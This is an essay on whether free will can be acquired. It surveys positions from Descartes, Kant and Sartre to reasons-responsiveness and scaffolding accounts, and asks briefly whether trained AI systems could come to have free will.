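# Whether free will can be acquired, and whether artificial agents could acquire it

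## What it means to ask whether free will can be acquired

Free will is the capacity to choose among courses of action with a certain kind of control over the choice. Nobody holds a baby accountable for pulling a visitor's hair, but an adult who did the same would owe at least an apology. One natural explanation for this difference is that people acquire free will as they grow up. Some philosophers think instead that human beings have free will from the start, simply because they are human, and that growing up only gives them the knowledge and self-control to use it.

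### Free will, determinism and the three main positions

Most of the dispute is about what sort of control counts as free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common answers. One is that an action is up to a person if she could have done something else instead, and the other is that it is up to her if she is its source. A philosopher can accept both. Many writers further define this control by its link with responsibility. A review of research from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes a person with free will as having the right kind of control to be an "apt target" of responsibility practices, meaning praise and blame, legal punishment and even divine judgement. Free will may not be enough for responsibility, however. Someone who serves a guest poisoned tea, with no way of knowing about the poison, freely chose to pour it but is not to blame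 for the death.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Philosophers usually define it in terms of entailment, meaning that a complete description of the world at one time, plus a complete statement of the laws, logically implies every truth about what happens afterwards. Helen Steward argues in *What is Determinism?* that philosophers should drop this definition, though she grants that it has become standard. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before a woman's birth, together with the laws, already settled that she would order the soup today.

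Alternative possibilities are the different things an agent is able to do at the time of choice. They are usually pictured as a forking path, with one past and more than one possible future. But "able" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, the woman could have ordered the salad only if that was possible with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was, which determinism rules out. On the looser reading, favoured by Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and their successors, she could have ordered the salad if she would have done so had she wanted to, which can be true even if determinism is true.

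The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates a well-known flaw in the looser reading with the example of Danielle, a girl who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. On the looser reading, she was able to pick up the blond puppy, because she would have done so if she had wanted to. Yet she could not have wanted to, and it seems plain that picking it up was never an option for her.

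Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Cases like Danielle's have not refuted it. Some compatibilists look for a better account of the ability to do otherwise. Others, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that responsible action requires this ability and look instead at how the action came about. They may ask, for instance, whether the agent endorsed the desire she acted on, or whether she could recognise reasons for acting and act on them.

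Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name, is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. One argument for this requirement is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. A related argument is that a free agent must be a source of her acts, contributing something that conditions outside her did not already guarantee, and under determinism such conditions guarantee everything. Both arguments are for incompatibilism, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) explains, is a thesis about what would follow if determinism were true. Libertarians add that we have free will, and conclude that determinism is false.

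Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will needed to deserve praise or blame merely for what they have done. A sceptic can agree that scolding a thief is useful, since it may prevent another theft, and still deny that the thief deserves it. Some sceptics base this view on determinism, while others think free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. Scepticism also leaves room for other kinds of freedom. Baruch Spinoza denied free will, yet he thought people could come to govern themselves to a greater or lesser degree, as true ideas about the world gave them more control over their emotions.

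For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers who worked in English-speaking countries or published in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 11.4% gave some other answer. (The shares total slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view.) PhilPeople's online results page, *Free will*, breaks down the other answers, which include 4.6% of respondents who were undecided and 2.5% who thought the question too unclear to answer. The page also compares similar groups of departments in 2009 and 2020, among which support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8% and support for both other views fell slightly.

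These figures cover only one profession. Three quarters of those invited did not take part, and Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that the sample leans towards English-language philosophy. The figures also provide almost no information about whether philosophers think free will can be acquired. A compatibilist who thinks free will consists in certain mental abilities still has to say whether those abilities develop on their own or need teaching. A libertarian could hold that the power to make undetermined choices is present at birth, or that it appears at age five.

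### Four senses of "acquired"

The question is difficult partly because "acquire" covers several different processes. People acquire their permanent teeth by maturing, for example, which takes only food, time and a normal body, not teaching or practice. If free will is acquired this way, newborns lack it and adults have it without having done anything to get it.

People learn to swim from experience, by trying, taking advice and trying again. A child who never goes near water does not learn, however well she grows. If free will is acquired in the same way, then upbringing matters a great deal, and some people could have more free will than others because they had better teachers or more practice.

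Shaping oneself by one's own choices is more than learning. Aristotle thought that a person who keeps choosing well or badly gradually forms a good or bad character, and that it is in our power to become either. Because the person's own choices form her character, she seems to deserve some of the credit for what she becomes. But the choices she made as a child also came from a character, and she had not chosen that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Aristotle's answer seems to "pass the buck" to those earlier choices. Self-shaping may well explain how someone who already chooses freely comes to have a different character, but it is much harder to see how it could produce the first free choice.

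Finally, other people can give someone a status. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at midnight on a particular birthday, and from then on her signature binds her, though nothing in her head has changed. Free will is closely tied to the practices of praising, blaming and punishing, but it is not a status of this sort if it is the control that makes someone a fitting target of blame, as the word "apt" in the John Templeton Foundation's definition suggests. People can blame someone who lacks that control, but they will be making a mistake. Treating a child as responsible may still help her become responsible, but only through what she learns from it.

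Writers do not always distinguish maturing from learning. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, ties everyday talk of choice and responsibility to the ordinary competences that humans "normally acquire" on the way to adulthood. His description is compatible with maturing, learning or any mixture of the two. He does not need to decide between them for his purposes, but the distinction has to be settled to know whether something other than a growing child could acquire free will.

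### Having it, using it and believing in it

A person can have a capacity without exercising it, as a fluent speaker of Portuguese does while she sleeps. On most views, the same is true of free will. List contrasts a premeditated crime with an accidental harm that a sleepwalker causes. The sleepwalker may be a competent adult when awake but cannot use that competence while asleep. An earlier version of the John Templeton Foundation (2019) review makes a similar distinction by considering both what abilities free agents need and whether humans have those abilities in the right conditions. So one failure to choose freely does not show that a person lacks the capacity, since something may have prevented them from exercising it.

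Having free will also differs from believing that one has it. Most people believe they have free will, and sceptics think they are all mistaken. Compatibilists think that sceptics, like other people, choose freely every day, even though sceptics don't believe they do.

A child learning to resist temptation illustrates all of this. Suppose a girl's parents tell her to leave a cake alone. At four she eats it as soon as they turn their backs, and at six she waits. She may have matured, so that the impulse no longer overwhelms her. She may have learned a trick, such as looking out of the window. She may have felt ashamed the last time and resolved to be someone who keeps her word, which would be a small act of self-shaping. Her parents may have begun to blame her at three for eating cake, before she could do much about it, in which case she had the status before the ability. And if she is tired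 and hungry one evening at six, she may eat the cake without having lost any ability she had that morning.

A small experiment suggests that children's belief in free will may also develop separately from their self-control. In *The Relationship Between Inhibitory Control and Free Will Beliefs*, Wente, Ting and colleagues (2016) showed 68 children aged four to six an enticing marble run, told them not to touch it and left them alone with it for five minutes. Half of the children left it alone. The researchers also asked whether the children could act against their own wishes, for example whether a child who loved ice cream could choose not to eat it or had to eat it because she liked it. Five-year-olds claimed this freedom more often than four-year-olds. Yet the older children were not reliably better at leaving the toy alone, and once the researchers allowed for age, children who claimed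 more freedom did not wait longer (the correlation was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of this size).

Among the 35 children who did the self-control tasks before answering the questions, those who claimed more freedom gave in sooner (a correlation of −0.43). This is weak evidence, because the group was small and the other 33 children showed no such pattern. But the distinction between believing that one is free to hold back and actually doing so doesn't depend on it. A child can say that she is free to hold back and then give in, or hold back while thinking that she had no choice.

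Self-control is at most one component of free will. A trained dog will wait beside a full bowl until its owner gives the word, but few people would call the dog responsible for its patience. Self-control also may not be a single ability. In the same experiment, age made no reliable difference on the test with the marbles, but six-year-olds did clearly better than four-year-olds on a second test, in which children had to say "day" to a picture of the night and "night" to a picture of the day.

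### Why the question bears on machines

List points out that people have argued at length about whether AI systems could be conscious or act morally, but have said surprisingly little about whether such systems could have free will. He thinks this matters because free will is often considered a precondition of moral responsibility, and so bears on whether an AI system could ever be responsible in its own right.

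Present-day AI systems get their abilities largely from training, in which engineers adjust a system over a very large number of examples or attempts until it does what they want. If free will must be inborn, or must be something that no outside process made, then training cannot supply it, and better training would produce only a better imitation. Training might supply free will if it is a set of capacities that children learn, since training can at least give a system new abilities, but researchers would still have to show that it produces the right ones.

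It is hard to require that free will not come from outside causes without also denying it to humans, who do not choose their genes, parents or first language. List observes that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, people could not have it either. Anyone who denies free will to machines because others made them therefore needs to identify a difference between training and upbringing that matters for freedom.

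A parliament could not give an AI system free will by declaring it a responsible person, because the system would work exactly as it did before. The system's own statement that it chose freely would not settle the question either. List cites a paper by Blum and Blum, who argue that a deterministic entity in a deterministic world cannot have free will as people usually understand it, but could still firmly believe that it does.

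## Free will as an inborn power and as an achievement

Anyone who thinks that people are born with free will has to explain why adults seem to have so much more control over what they do than toddlers. René Descartes, Immanuel Kant and Jean-Paul Sartre all thought that a being either has freedom or lacks it. They attributed the difference between children and adults to knowledge, skill or character instead.

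### A freedom that cannot grow

In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes asks why people make mistakes if the God who made them is no deceiver. He answers that judging takes two faculties, the understanding, which presents ideas, and the will, which accepts or rejects them. The understanding is limited, but the will can accept or reject anything, so people make mistakes when they let it judge matters they do not understand.

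Descartes can imagine a greater version of any of his other abilities, such as memory, but not of his will. God's will has more knowledge and power behind it, but considered purely as a will, it seems to Descartes no greater than his own. He takes willing to consist only in being able to do or not do a given thing, so nothing can be added to it, and nothing can be taken away because the will is single and indivisible.

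Even if free will is inborn, people can get better at using it. Descartes thinks that by repeated meditation he can fix in his memory a resolution never to judge where the truth is unclear, and so acquire the habit of not erring. He also thinks liberty comes in grades. A person who has no reason to prefer either option has the lowest grade, and the more clearly she sees what is true and good, the more freely she chooses it.

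Descartes holds that the will has no parts and cannot grow, but also that freedom has grades, and it is not obvious how both can be true. *Cartesian Autonomy*, a paper on the Fourth Meditation, finds two seemingly incompatible accounts of freedom there. Descartes first describes freedom as the ability to go either way, then corrects himself and describes it as following one's understanding without feeling any outside force. The first account fits his claim that the will cannot grow. But a two-year-old who refuses her dinner can already go either way, so this ability cannot explain why people blame adults and not toddlers. If freedom means following what one clearly understands, she has much less of it than an adult and will gain more as she learns.

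Kant has a different reason for denying that freedom develops, which is that development happens in time. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argues that every event in time results from earlier events, and that the past is no longer in anyone's power. If a theft were only an event in time, the thief could not have left it undone, even if its causes were his own thoughts and desires. Kant says that freedom that consisted only in having such inner causes would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device that turns meat over a fire by itself once someone has wound it up.

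Kant defends freedom by considering the same person in two ways. A thief, as he appears in experience, is part of a chain of causes. But Kant also considers the thief as he is in himself, outside time. As such, he answers only to laws he gives himself through reason, and the character he shows over his life is his own doing. Kant grants that if we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, but he thinks we could still call the man free.

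Kant applies this to people who behave badly from early childhood, despite an education that did others good, and so seem to be born villains. Others blame them anyway, and the children themselves accept the blame. Kant concludes that we must suppose that even a character like this comes from a free choice. He allows that people can gradually build habits of dutiful conduct, but he thinks becoming a good person takes a change in one's deepest principle, which practice alone cannot bring about.

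The born villains are weak evidence. People may blame them out of anger, and children can learn to accept blame they don't deserve. It is also hard to understand how anyone makes a choice outside time, or what it would mean for a particular child to have made one.

Kant's other argument, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), starts from what reasoning requires rather than from how people blame each other. He says that freedom must belong to every rational being that has a will, and that supposed facts about human nature could never establish it. Such a being cannot reason about what to do while believing that something outside it steers its reasoning. It therefore has to act under the idea that it is free, and the moral law binds it just as if its freedom had been proved. Commentators often object that Kant has not shown that we are rational beings with wills, or that he uses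 "free" in two senses. Saunders tries to answer both objections in *Some hope for Kant's Groundwork III*. Even if he succeeds, the argument concerns what a rational being must assume about itself, and leaves open when a growing child becomes a rational being.

Sartre ties freedom to human consciousness itself. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he writes that "freedom is not free not to be free", so even refusing to choose is a choice. People can acquire what he calls techniques, from skiing to grammar, and he admits that they get them from others. Speakers do not invent the rule for the agreement of participles, for example, but each uses it to say something of her own. Sartre describes people as free "in condition", meaning that they must choose within a world they did not choose.

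Sartre also denies that new techniques make anyone freer. He says a petty noble in the south of France around 1200 had infinite possibilities of choice, and "we do not possess more". The noble did not miss having an aeroplane, because he made all his plans in a world where aeroplanes had no place. Sartre is just as strict about character in *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), where he argues that people would like to be born cowards or heroes, but that a coward makes himself one by what he does and can always stop being one.

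Sartre is probably right that the noble felt no lack. But a man who has spent his whole life in a cell and has never heard of the sea doesn't plan to sail, and it would be odd to conclude that he is as free as a sailor. Sartre could reply that by freedom he means choosing, not getting what one wants. That reply makes everyone equally free by leaving out most of the ways people's freedom seems to differ.

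### Freedom as something people work towards

A much older tradition starts from those differences. Aristotle had no term that exactly matches "free will", but in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that children and animals act voluntarily without making choices, because choice involves deliberation. In Book II he argues that virtues arise neither by nature nor against it. Throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times will not train it to move upwards, but human nature allows people to acquire virtues through practice, as builders learn by building.

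This seems circular, since one would apparently have to be just already to do just things. Aristotle replies that a person can write something grammatical by luck, or with a teacher's help, before she knows grammar. Similarly, a girl can return a borrowed toy because her father tells her to, and only later return things because she sees that it is fair and cares about that.

Book III, chapter 5, turns to responsibility for the result. Aristotle compares an unjust man to someone who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors. At one time he could have stayed healthy, but now he cannot recover just by wishing to, any more than he can call back a stone he has thrown. An opponent might say that everyone pursues what seems good to them, and that what seems good depends on their character. Aristotle answers that people are partly responsible for their own characters. This is easier to defend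 than complete self-creation, since parents and laws can supply the rest, though he does not say how large each person's share is. (Robert Kane's self-forming actions, undetermined choices that shape a person's later character, are a modern attempt to identify it.)

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, treated becoming able to choose and learning to choose well as separate achievements. Ancient reports of their theory compare the newborn mind to a blank sheet of papyrus. Memories of similar things build up into general concepts, and reason forms from these by the age of seven, or fourteen in some reports. A small child who is insulted just reacts, but someone with reason can ask whether the insult is actually something bad, and accept or reject the thought that it is. Nearly everyone develops this ability, and the Stoics held people responsible for the thoughts they accepted.

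The Stoics said that only the wise are free and that everyone else is a slave to fear and appetite. They thought of this freedom as an achievement, but not one that a person gains by degrees. They compared people who fall just short of wisdom to someone drowning an arm's length below the surface, who is drowning as surely as someone on the seabed. This freedom cannot be the control that responsibility requires, because the Stoics also blamed people who lacked it.

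In the 1932 edition of *Ethics*, written with James Tufts, the American philosopher John Dewey says that people are born with the potential for freedom, because they can grow and take an active part in their growth, but that they have to acquire actual freedom. They are free to the degree that they look for ways to develop and resist settling into fixed habits. Dewey also thought of responsibility as forward-looking. Parents hold a child to account so that she will consider the consequences next time, even if she could not have been expected to consider them this time. Later accounts of free will as a learned skill have much in common with this view.

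An incompatibilist will say that Dewey has changed the subject. If the distant past determined everything a person would ever learn, then learning has made her more adaptable without making her the source of what she does. Dewey would probably have rejected this standard, because he looked for freedom in what a person can become rather than in what caused her choices. But facts about how much people grow cannot show which standard is right.

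### O'Connor's threshold and degrees

Timothy O'Connor, a contemporary libertarian, thinks that freedom can grow but depends on a fixed capacity. In his view, the person herself, and not only events inside her, causes a free decision. "Degrees of freedom" (2009) proposes that the freedom of a conscious choice varies along several dimensions, but that no choice is free at all unless the person has a capacity that she either has or lacks entirely. Voting is a rough comparison. A citizen either has a vote or doesn't, but her vote gives her more say when there are several candidates and she knows what they stand for.

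The all-or-nothing part makes some sense if free choices are ones that the person herself causes. She may be under more or less pressure from her desires, and she may see few options or many, but it is hard to say what it would mean to half have the power to decide. Elsewhere O'Connor describes how freedom can grow once this power is present. Children start with tendencies and circumstances they did not choose, but with luck, the options they take seriously later in life increasingly reflect their own earlier choices.

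In *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, Murray objects that O'Connor begs the question when he argues that nothing causally determines free acts. Even if Murray is right, free will could still have both a threshold and degrees. A compatibilist might say that a person needs some ability to weigh reasons before she can choose freely, and that she becomes freer as that ability improves.

Other philosophers give degrees a larger role. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, uses weakness of will and addiction to argue that people are often neither wholly free nor wholly unfree. Roughly, he thinks behaviour is free to the extent that the agent is "rationalizable", meaning that her reasons make sense of what she does. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, holds that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons for or against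 it. On accounts like these, a child's choices could become free gradually, perhaps without crossing a sharp line.

### A person recovering from addiction

Suppose a woman has been drinking heavily for ten years. Every morning she resolves to stop, but most evenings she finishes a bottle of wine. She spends three months in treatment, and two years later she walks past the wine shop on her way home without much thought. She has clearly regained something, but on Sartre's view it cannot be freedom, because she was as free as anyone throughout.

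O'Connor's distinction fits the case better. Even in her worst year, she stayed sober on days when she had to drive her daughter somewhere, and she rang the clinic herself. This suggests that she never lost the general capacity to choose, but that its range shrank. When a bottle was open at nine in the evening, stopping was barely an option for her. When she recovers, the range comes back. The phone call is only limited evidence, though, because being able to ring a clinic on Tuesday morning does not show that she could have refused a drink on Monday night.

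Some of her abilities after treatment are new. She has learned to take a different route home when she is tired and to phone her sister when a craving starts, neither of which she could do at twenty, before she ever drank. Aristotle and Dewey describe this part of her recovery better than anyone who describes it only as regaining a capacity. Aristotle says in the *Categories* that a bad man who takes up a better way of life may improve by small steps until he has changed completely.

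The case is harder if she drinks so much one night that she becomes delirious. O'Connor could say that she still has the capacity but cannot use it, or that she loses it until her brain recovers. Her behavior that night could not show which is correct, because she would behave the same way with a capacity that has no range as with no capacity.

Sehon and Kaiserman can avoid this problem by asking only how well she responds to reasons at each moment. But while delirious, she might respond to reasons no better than a newborn does, although she will be able to weigh them again by the next afternoon and the newborn will need years. So the distinction between having a capacity and using it still matters, even if people acquire the capacity itself gradually.

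### Beginning without free will

These views differ greatly on how a being that began without free will would have to acquire it. Descartes thought his will came from God. If the will has no parts, it could not be built up in stages, so a being without one would have to receive it whole. Practice could then only improve how the being used it.

On Kant's view, nothing that happened to such a being over time could make it free. If it came to reason about what to do, it would have to think of itself as free, and the moral law would apply to it. But Kant also warns that this sense of freedom could be an illusion. He says that if our lives in time were all there was to us, we would be thinking versions of the mechanical figures Jacques de Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century. For Sartre, such a being would have to stop being a thing to become free. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's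 *Jean Paul Sartre* explains that he contrasts the radical freedom of human beings with the "unproblematic being" of things, and a thing could not gain that freedom by learning techniques.

Aristotle requires less at the start. The being would need a nature that training can change, which a stone lacks, and others to guide it until it could act for reasons of its own. The Stoics would also require enough experience for reason to form. They require wisdom too, but that is too high a standard for the control that responsibility requires, since almost no human adult would meet it. Dewey would require the being to take an interest in its own learning, not just change in response to rewards.

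On O'Connor's view, a being would have to acquire the capacity to choose and then widen its range of choices. Practice could help with the second task but not the first, because a being that cannot yet choose cannot choose to practise. It would have to get the capacity by growing, or through training that others started, as when the father made his daughter return the toy.

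## Free will as a learned skill

Practice can help someone acquire free will only if free will consists at least partly of things people can practise. A likely candidate is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and act on them. Many compatibilists think this capacity is the kind of control that responsibility requires.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They divide the capacity into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose in accordance with those reasons. A smoker who knows that cigarettes are ruining his lungs but lights another one has recognised a reason without reacting to it.

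Fischer and Ravizza look at more than what a person actually did. They consider the process that produced the action, which they call its mechanism, and ask what it would have produced in other situations where she had good reason to act differently. Ordinary deliberation is one such mechanism, and an overwhelming craving is another. (They also require the mechanism to be the person's own, which depends on her history.)

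Fischer and Ravizza then have to decide how often the mechanism must respond. The strongest standard requires a person to recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever she has one. This would excuse every thief who knew he shouldn't steal. The weakest standard requires her to do so in only one possible situation. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* challenges this standard with a shoplifter who meets it but does not seem responsible. An example would be a man who would put a stolen razor back if it cost nine dollars, but not if it cost eight or ten, and not if the shopkeeper begged him. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

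Their solution, moderate reasons-responsiveness, requires more receptivity than reactivity. The person must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that other people can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. But she needs to react to a sufficient reason in only one situation. This fits how people usually blame each other. They readily blame someone who saw that an act was wrong and did it anyway, but hesitate to blame someone who could not see that it was wrong.

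Suppose Daniel, who is nineteen, drives home from work every evening well above the speed limit. Here are ten situations that would give him good reason to slow down. Four mainly concern himself: a police car behind him, ice, thick fog and a warning light on the dashboard. The other six concern other people: a cyclist, children playing by the kerb, an old man about to cross, road workers, a frightened passenger and a street where everyone is asleep.

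At first, Daniel would recognise only the four reasons that concern himself, and would slow down only for the police car and the ice. After a year of practice, he would recognise every reason except the sleeping street, and would also slow down for the fog, the cyclist, the children and the road workers.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons he recognises | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
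| Reasons he acts on | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of recognised reasons that he acts on | 50% | 67% |

Most of his improvement comes from recognising more reasons. If he had learned to recognise nine reasons but still acted on only half of them, he would slow down in 4.5 situations on average. If he had become better at acting on reasons but still recognised only four, he would slow down in about 2.7.

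Before practice, Daniel reacts to reasons often enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, but he probably fails their test because he recognises no reasons that concern other people. Afterwards he passes, and he would pass even if he slowed down only for the police car. Practice therefore exposes him to more blame, because when he speeds past the old man now, he knows why he shouldn't.

The totals depend on which ten situations one picks, and Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the pattern of reasons a person recognises, not the number. A driver who noticed children only when they wore red coats might recognise quite a few reasons, but in a strange pattern.

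It is less clear that reacting once is enough. Fischer and Ravizza argue that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing that psychopathy suggests at least two separate systems for reacting to reasons. Alfred Mele also objected that Fischer and Ravizza require too little reactivity, as *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) recounts. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia might leave his house if it were on fire, but be unable to leave it for his daughter's wedding next door. It would be harsh to blame him for missing the wedding just because he could have escaped a fire.

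People can also learn to react to reasons they already recognise. Lau and Hiemisch (2017), in *Functional Freedom*, imagine a woman who panics in exams and runs out of the room. After successful therapy, she can stay and answer the questions. She presumably knew all along that she had reason to stay, and therapy gave her the ability to act on it in exams. If therapy for exams would not also help her on a high ladder, people may acquire reactivity to reasons for one kind of situation at a time.

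### Know-how in deliberation

Calling these abilities a skill implies that people learn them, rather than just gaining them over time as they gain height. John Riser's "Free Will as a Skill" (2015) treats freedom as learned know-how in deliberation. Know-how differs from knowledge of facts, so someone can read a book about swimming and still be unable to swim.

A woman who gets a job offer from another city at twenty-two might compare the two salaries and say yes. At forty she might also try to imagine an ordinary Tuesday in the new job, and call someone who has left the company. She might wait until the weekend to reply, because she has noticed that she agrees to things when people flatter her. She learned to do this partly by making decisions she regretted, without anyone giving her a rule.

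McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, distinguishes skills from simpler dispositions such as the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because of its structure at a given moment, and it stays fragile without any upkeep. Skills take work to develop and keep, and people who stop speaking a childhood language may lose it. McGeer draws on the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished skills from habits. Each performance of a habit copies the one before, while someone exercising a skill adjusts each performance based on what happened last time. She thinks responding to reasons is a skill in this sense.

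If she is right, an adult can lose some free will without injury or illness. A manager whose staff agree with everything he says for twenty years might become worse at noticing reasons against his plans, even though his brain is healthy.

### Self-control without a fixed supply of willpower

Bermúdez (2021), in *The skill of self-control*, argues that self-control is a skill rather than a resource, such as energy, or a basic capacity, such as working memory. It can look like a resource because people often feel that they have run out of it. People with good self-control know which method to use in a given situation, and they notice when it isn't working and try another.

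His main illustration comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with four- and five-year-olds. Each child could eat one treat straight away, often a marshmallow, or wait for the experimenter to return and get two. Some children covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one of the most successful took a nap. The researchers also told some children what to think about. Children who thought about the marshmallow's chewiness and sweetness waited less than five minutes on average, while those who thought of it as a fluffy cloud waited about thirteen, and those who imagined it was only a picture waited about seventeen.

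A few words from an adult are unlikely to have given these children more willpower. Even if the fuel theory is right and thinking about clouds makes waiting use less fuel, a child can learn to think about clouds, so how long she can wait depends partly on what she knows. The experiment doesn't show that the children learned anything lasting, since an adult chose the method for them. Trials can test whether training has lasting effects.

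Bermúdez also explains how people could guide their self-control while they are using it. They begin with a general aim, such as getting two marshmallows, and form a more specific intention, such as looking at the wall. The feeling of mental effort then gives them a rough idea of how hard it is to continue. If looking at the wall becomes exhausting, a child might start singing instead. Studies have found that children who try more methods, and more varied ones, tend to wait more successfully. Adults also do better at exercising, eating well and giving up smoking when they plan exactly what they will do and when, as one would expect if forming good intentions is part of the skill.

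People who get better at resisting temptation tend to need to do it less often. Someone who has often struggled not to buy wine eventually learns to avoid the wine aisle, and later she may shop elsewhere by habit. Bermúdez therefore calls this skill "self-effacing". How hard she fights temptation is a poor measure of her self-control, because she has arranged her life so that she rarely has to fight it.

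### Functional freedom

Lau and Hiemisch, who are psychologists, try to describe how free a particular decision is. They define functional freedom as the capacity to shape complex decisions consciously according to one's own values and needs. They think it varies along three dimensions:

- Self-reflection concerns how the person decides. A decision is freer if she thinks about her options and her own reasons, and less free if she acts on habit.
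- Underdetermination concerns the choice itself. Choosing between a fresh apple and a rotten one leaves almost nothing to decide. Choosing between giving an important talk and going sailing with an old friend, who is free only that weekend, leaves a great deal.
- Rationality concerns the person. It includes self-control, self-knowledge and a working memory, as well as values to guide her. The values need not be good ones, and Lau and Hiemisch accept that a sadistic dictator could decide freely.

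They call a decision underdetermined when the person's motives are closely balanced, even if the decision has a sufficient cause. They think the model is compatible with determinism, and they leave aside the dispute about whether free will is compatible with it.

They propose that a decision's overall freedom is a weighted sum of its scores on the three dimensions. They prefer adding to multiplying because a very low score on one dimension would pull down the product however high the other scores were. Their example is Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. His captors left him almost no options, but by reflecting he could still decide not to hate them.

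However, adding the scores can have the strange result that a delirious person's decision counts as freer than a healthy person's. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 10 and all three count equally. A delirious woman facing an agonising decision about her father's care scores 9 for underdetermination and 0 for the other two, for a total of 9. A healthy woman who picks the fresh apple without thinking scores 8 for rationality and 0 for the other two, for a total of 8. Lau and Hiemisch do say that a free decider must have values she can reflect on. Making this a minimum requirement, much like O'Connor's threshold, would avoid the problem.

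Descartes gave the lowest grade of freedom to choices between evenly matched options, but Lau and Hiemisch consider a decision less free when the answer is obvious. People's feelings seem to support Descartes, since in one study Lau and Hiemisch report, people felt freer when choices were easy and turned out well. They reply that feeling free and being free may depend on different conditions.

The model implies that people can gain and lose freedom. Lau and Hiemisch suggest that education, meditation and taking on difficult responsibilities would increase it over time. A man who settled every choice by flipping a coin would probably lose some of it, because he would forget how to weigh options and others would stop trusting him with important decisions. These are predictions rather than findings. When Lau and Hiemisch published the model, they had not found a valid way to quantify its three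 dimensions.

A measure that rewards conscious thought could also underrate skilled people. The woman who now avoids the wine aisle by habit would score low for self-reflection each time she shopped, even though she has become better at living as she wants. Lavazza's approach in *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) suits her better. He links free will to a set of general skills that people can use without consciously controlling every moment, and suggests starting to measure it with tests of mental control. Such tests would measure her abilities rather than how she makes a particular decision, which is what Lau and Hiemisch's model measures.

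### How blame can teach

Children learn to respond to reasons with help from other people. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasts two kinds of attitude people take towards each other. They have "reactive" attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, towards those they regard as responsible. They take an "objective" attitude towards others, whom they regard as people to manage, treat or train.

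Strawson thought that parents of young children have to combine the two. A small child is still becoming fully capable of having reactive attitudes and of being a proper target of them. Her parents therefore gradually shift from managing her to resenting and forgiving her in earnest, a process in which, in Strawson's words, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances."

McGeer goes further and argues that holding people responsible helps to make them responsible. She calls reactive attitudes "proleptic", meaning that they help to create the capacity they presuppose. Suppose Leo, who is seven, promises to feed a neighbour's rabbit for a weekend but forgets on Sunday. The neighbour is upset and tells him that the rabbit was hungry and she was relying on him. She is treating him as someone who could have remembered, though he may barely have had that ability.

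On McGeer's account, when the neighbour blames Leo, she is asking him for an answer. He might have an excuse. If he doesn't, she is asking him to see that the promise and the rabbit's hunger gave him reasons he had missed, to regret missing them and to commit to doing better. Leo says sorry and suggests putting a note on the fridge. The neighbour forgives him, and the next month she gives him the key again. He now has another chance to act on the same reasons, and her trust makes him more confident that he can. If she had concluded that seven-year-olds are unreliable and hired someone else, he would not have had a second try.

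Leo might instead be indignant, because he thought the neighbour was coming home on Sunday. McGeer treats this as an equally good outcome if the two of them then work out who misunderstood, which may turn out to be the neighbour. Training a dog is different because the dog can't point out that its owner has been unfair.

McGeer thinks moral reasons in particular require this kind of exchange. An archer practising alone can see where the arrow lands. But people interpret and revise moral norms together, so Leo needs other people's responses to learn what a promise to a neighbour demands. Adults need these responses too, because the norms keep changing and the skill can fade.

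Leo's story is only an illustration, and blame can easily teach the wrong thing. If the neighbour had screamed at him, he might have learned to lie about the rabbit, responding to her temper rather than to the animal's hunger. Divers (2017) warns in *inculcating agency* that adults who are too prescriptive in teaching children to think for themselves may prevent them from doing so. He distinguishes a "proto-agent", who can only explain her reasons by saying that someone told her, from a true agent, who has examined her reasons and made them her own.

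It is also unclear how much of this capacity a person needs before blame is appropriate. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) quotes McGeer as requiring only "susceptibility to the scaffolding power of the reactive attitudes". A three-year-old who cries when her brother is angry with her may already have a little of this susceptibility, yet few people would call her responsible. McGeer could answer that the capacity comes in degrees and that blame should too, but that would leave open how much is enough for ordinary adult blame.

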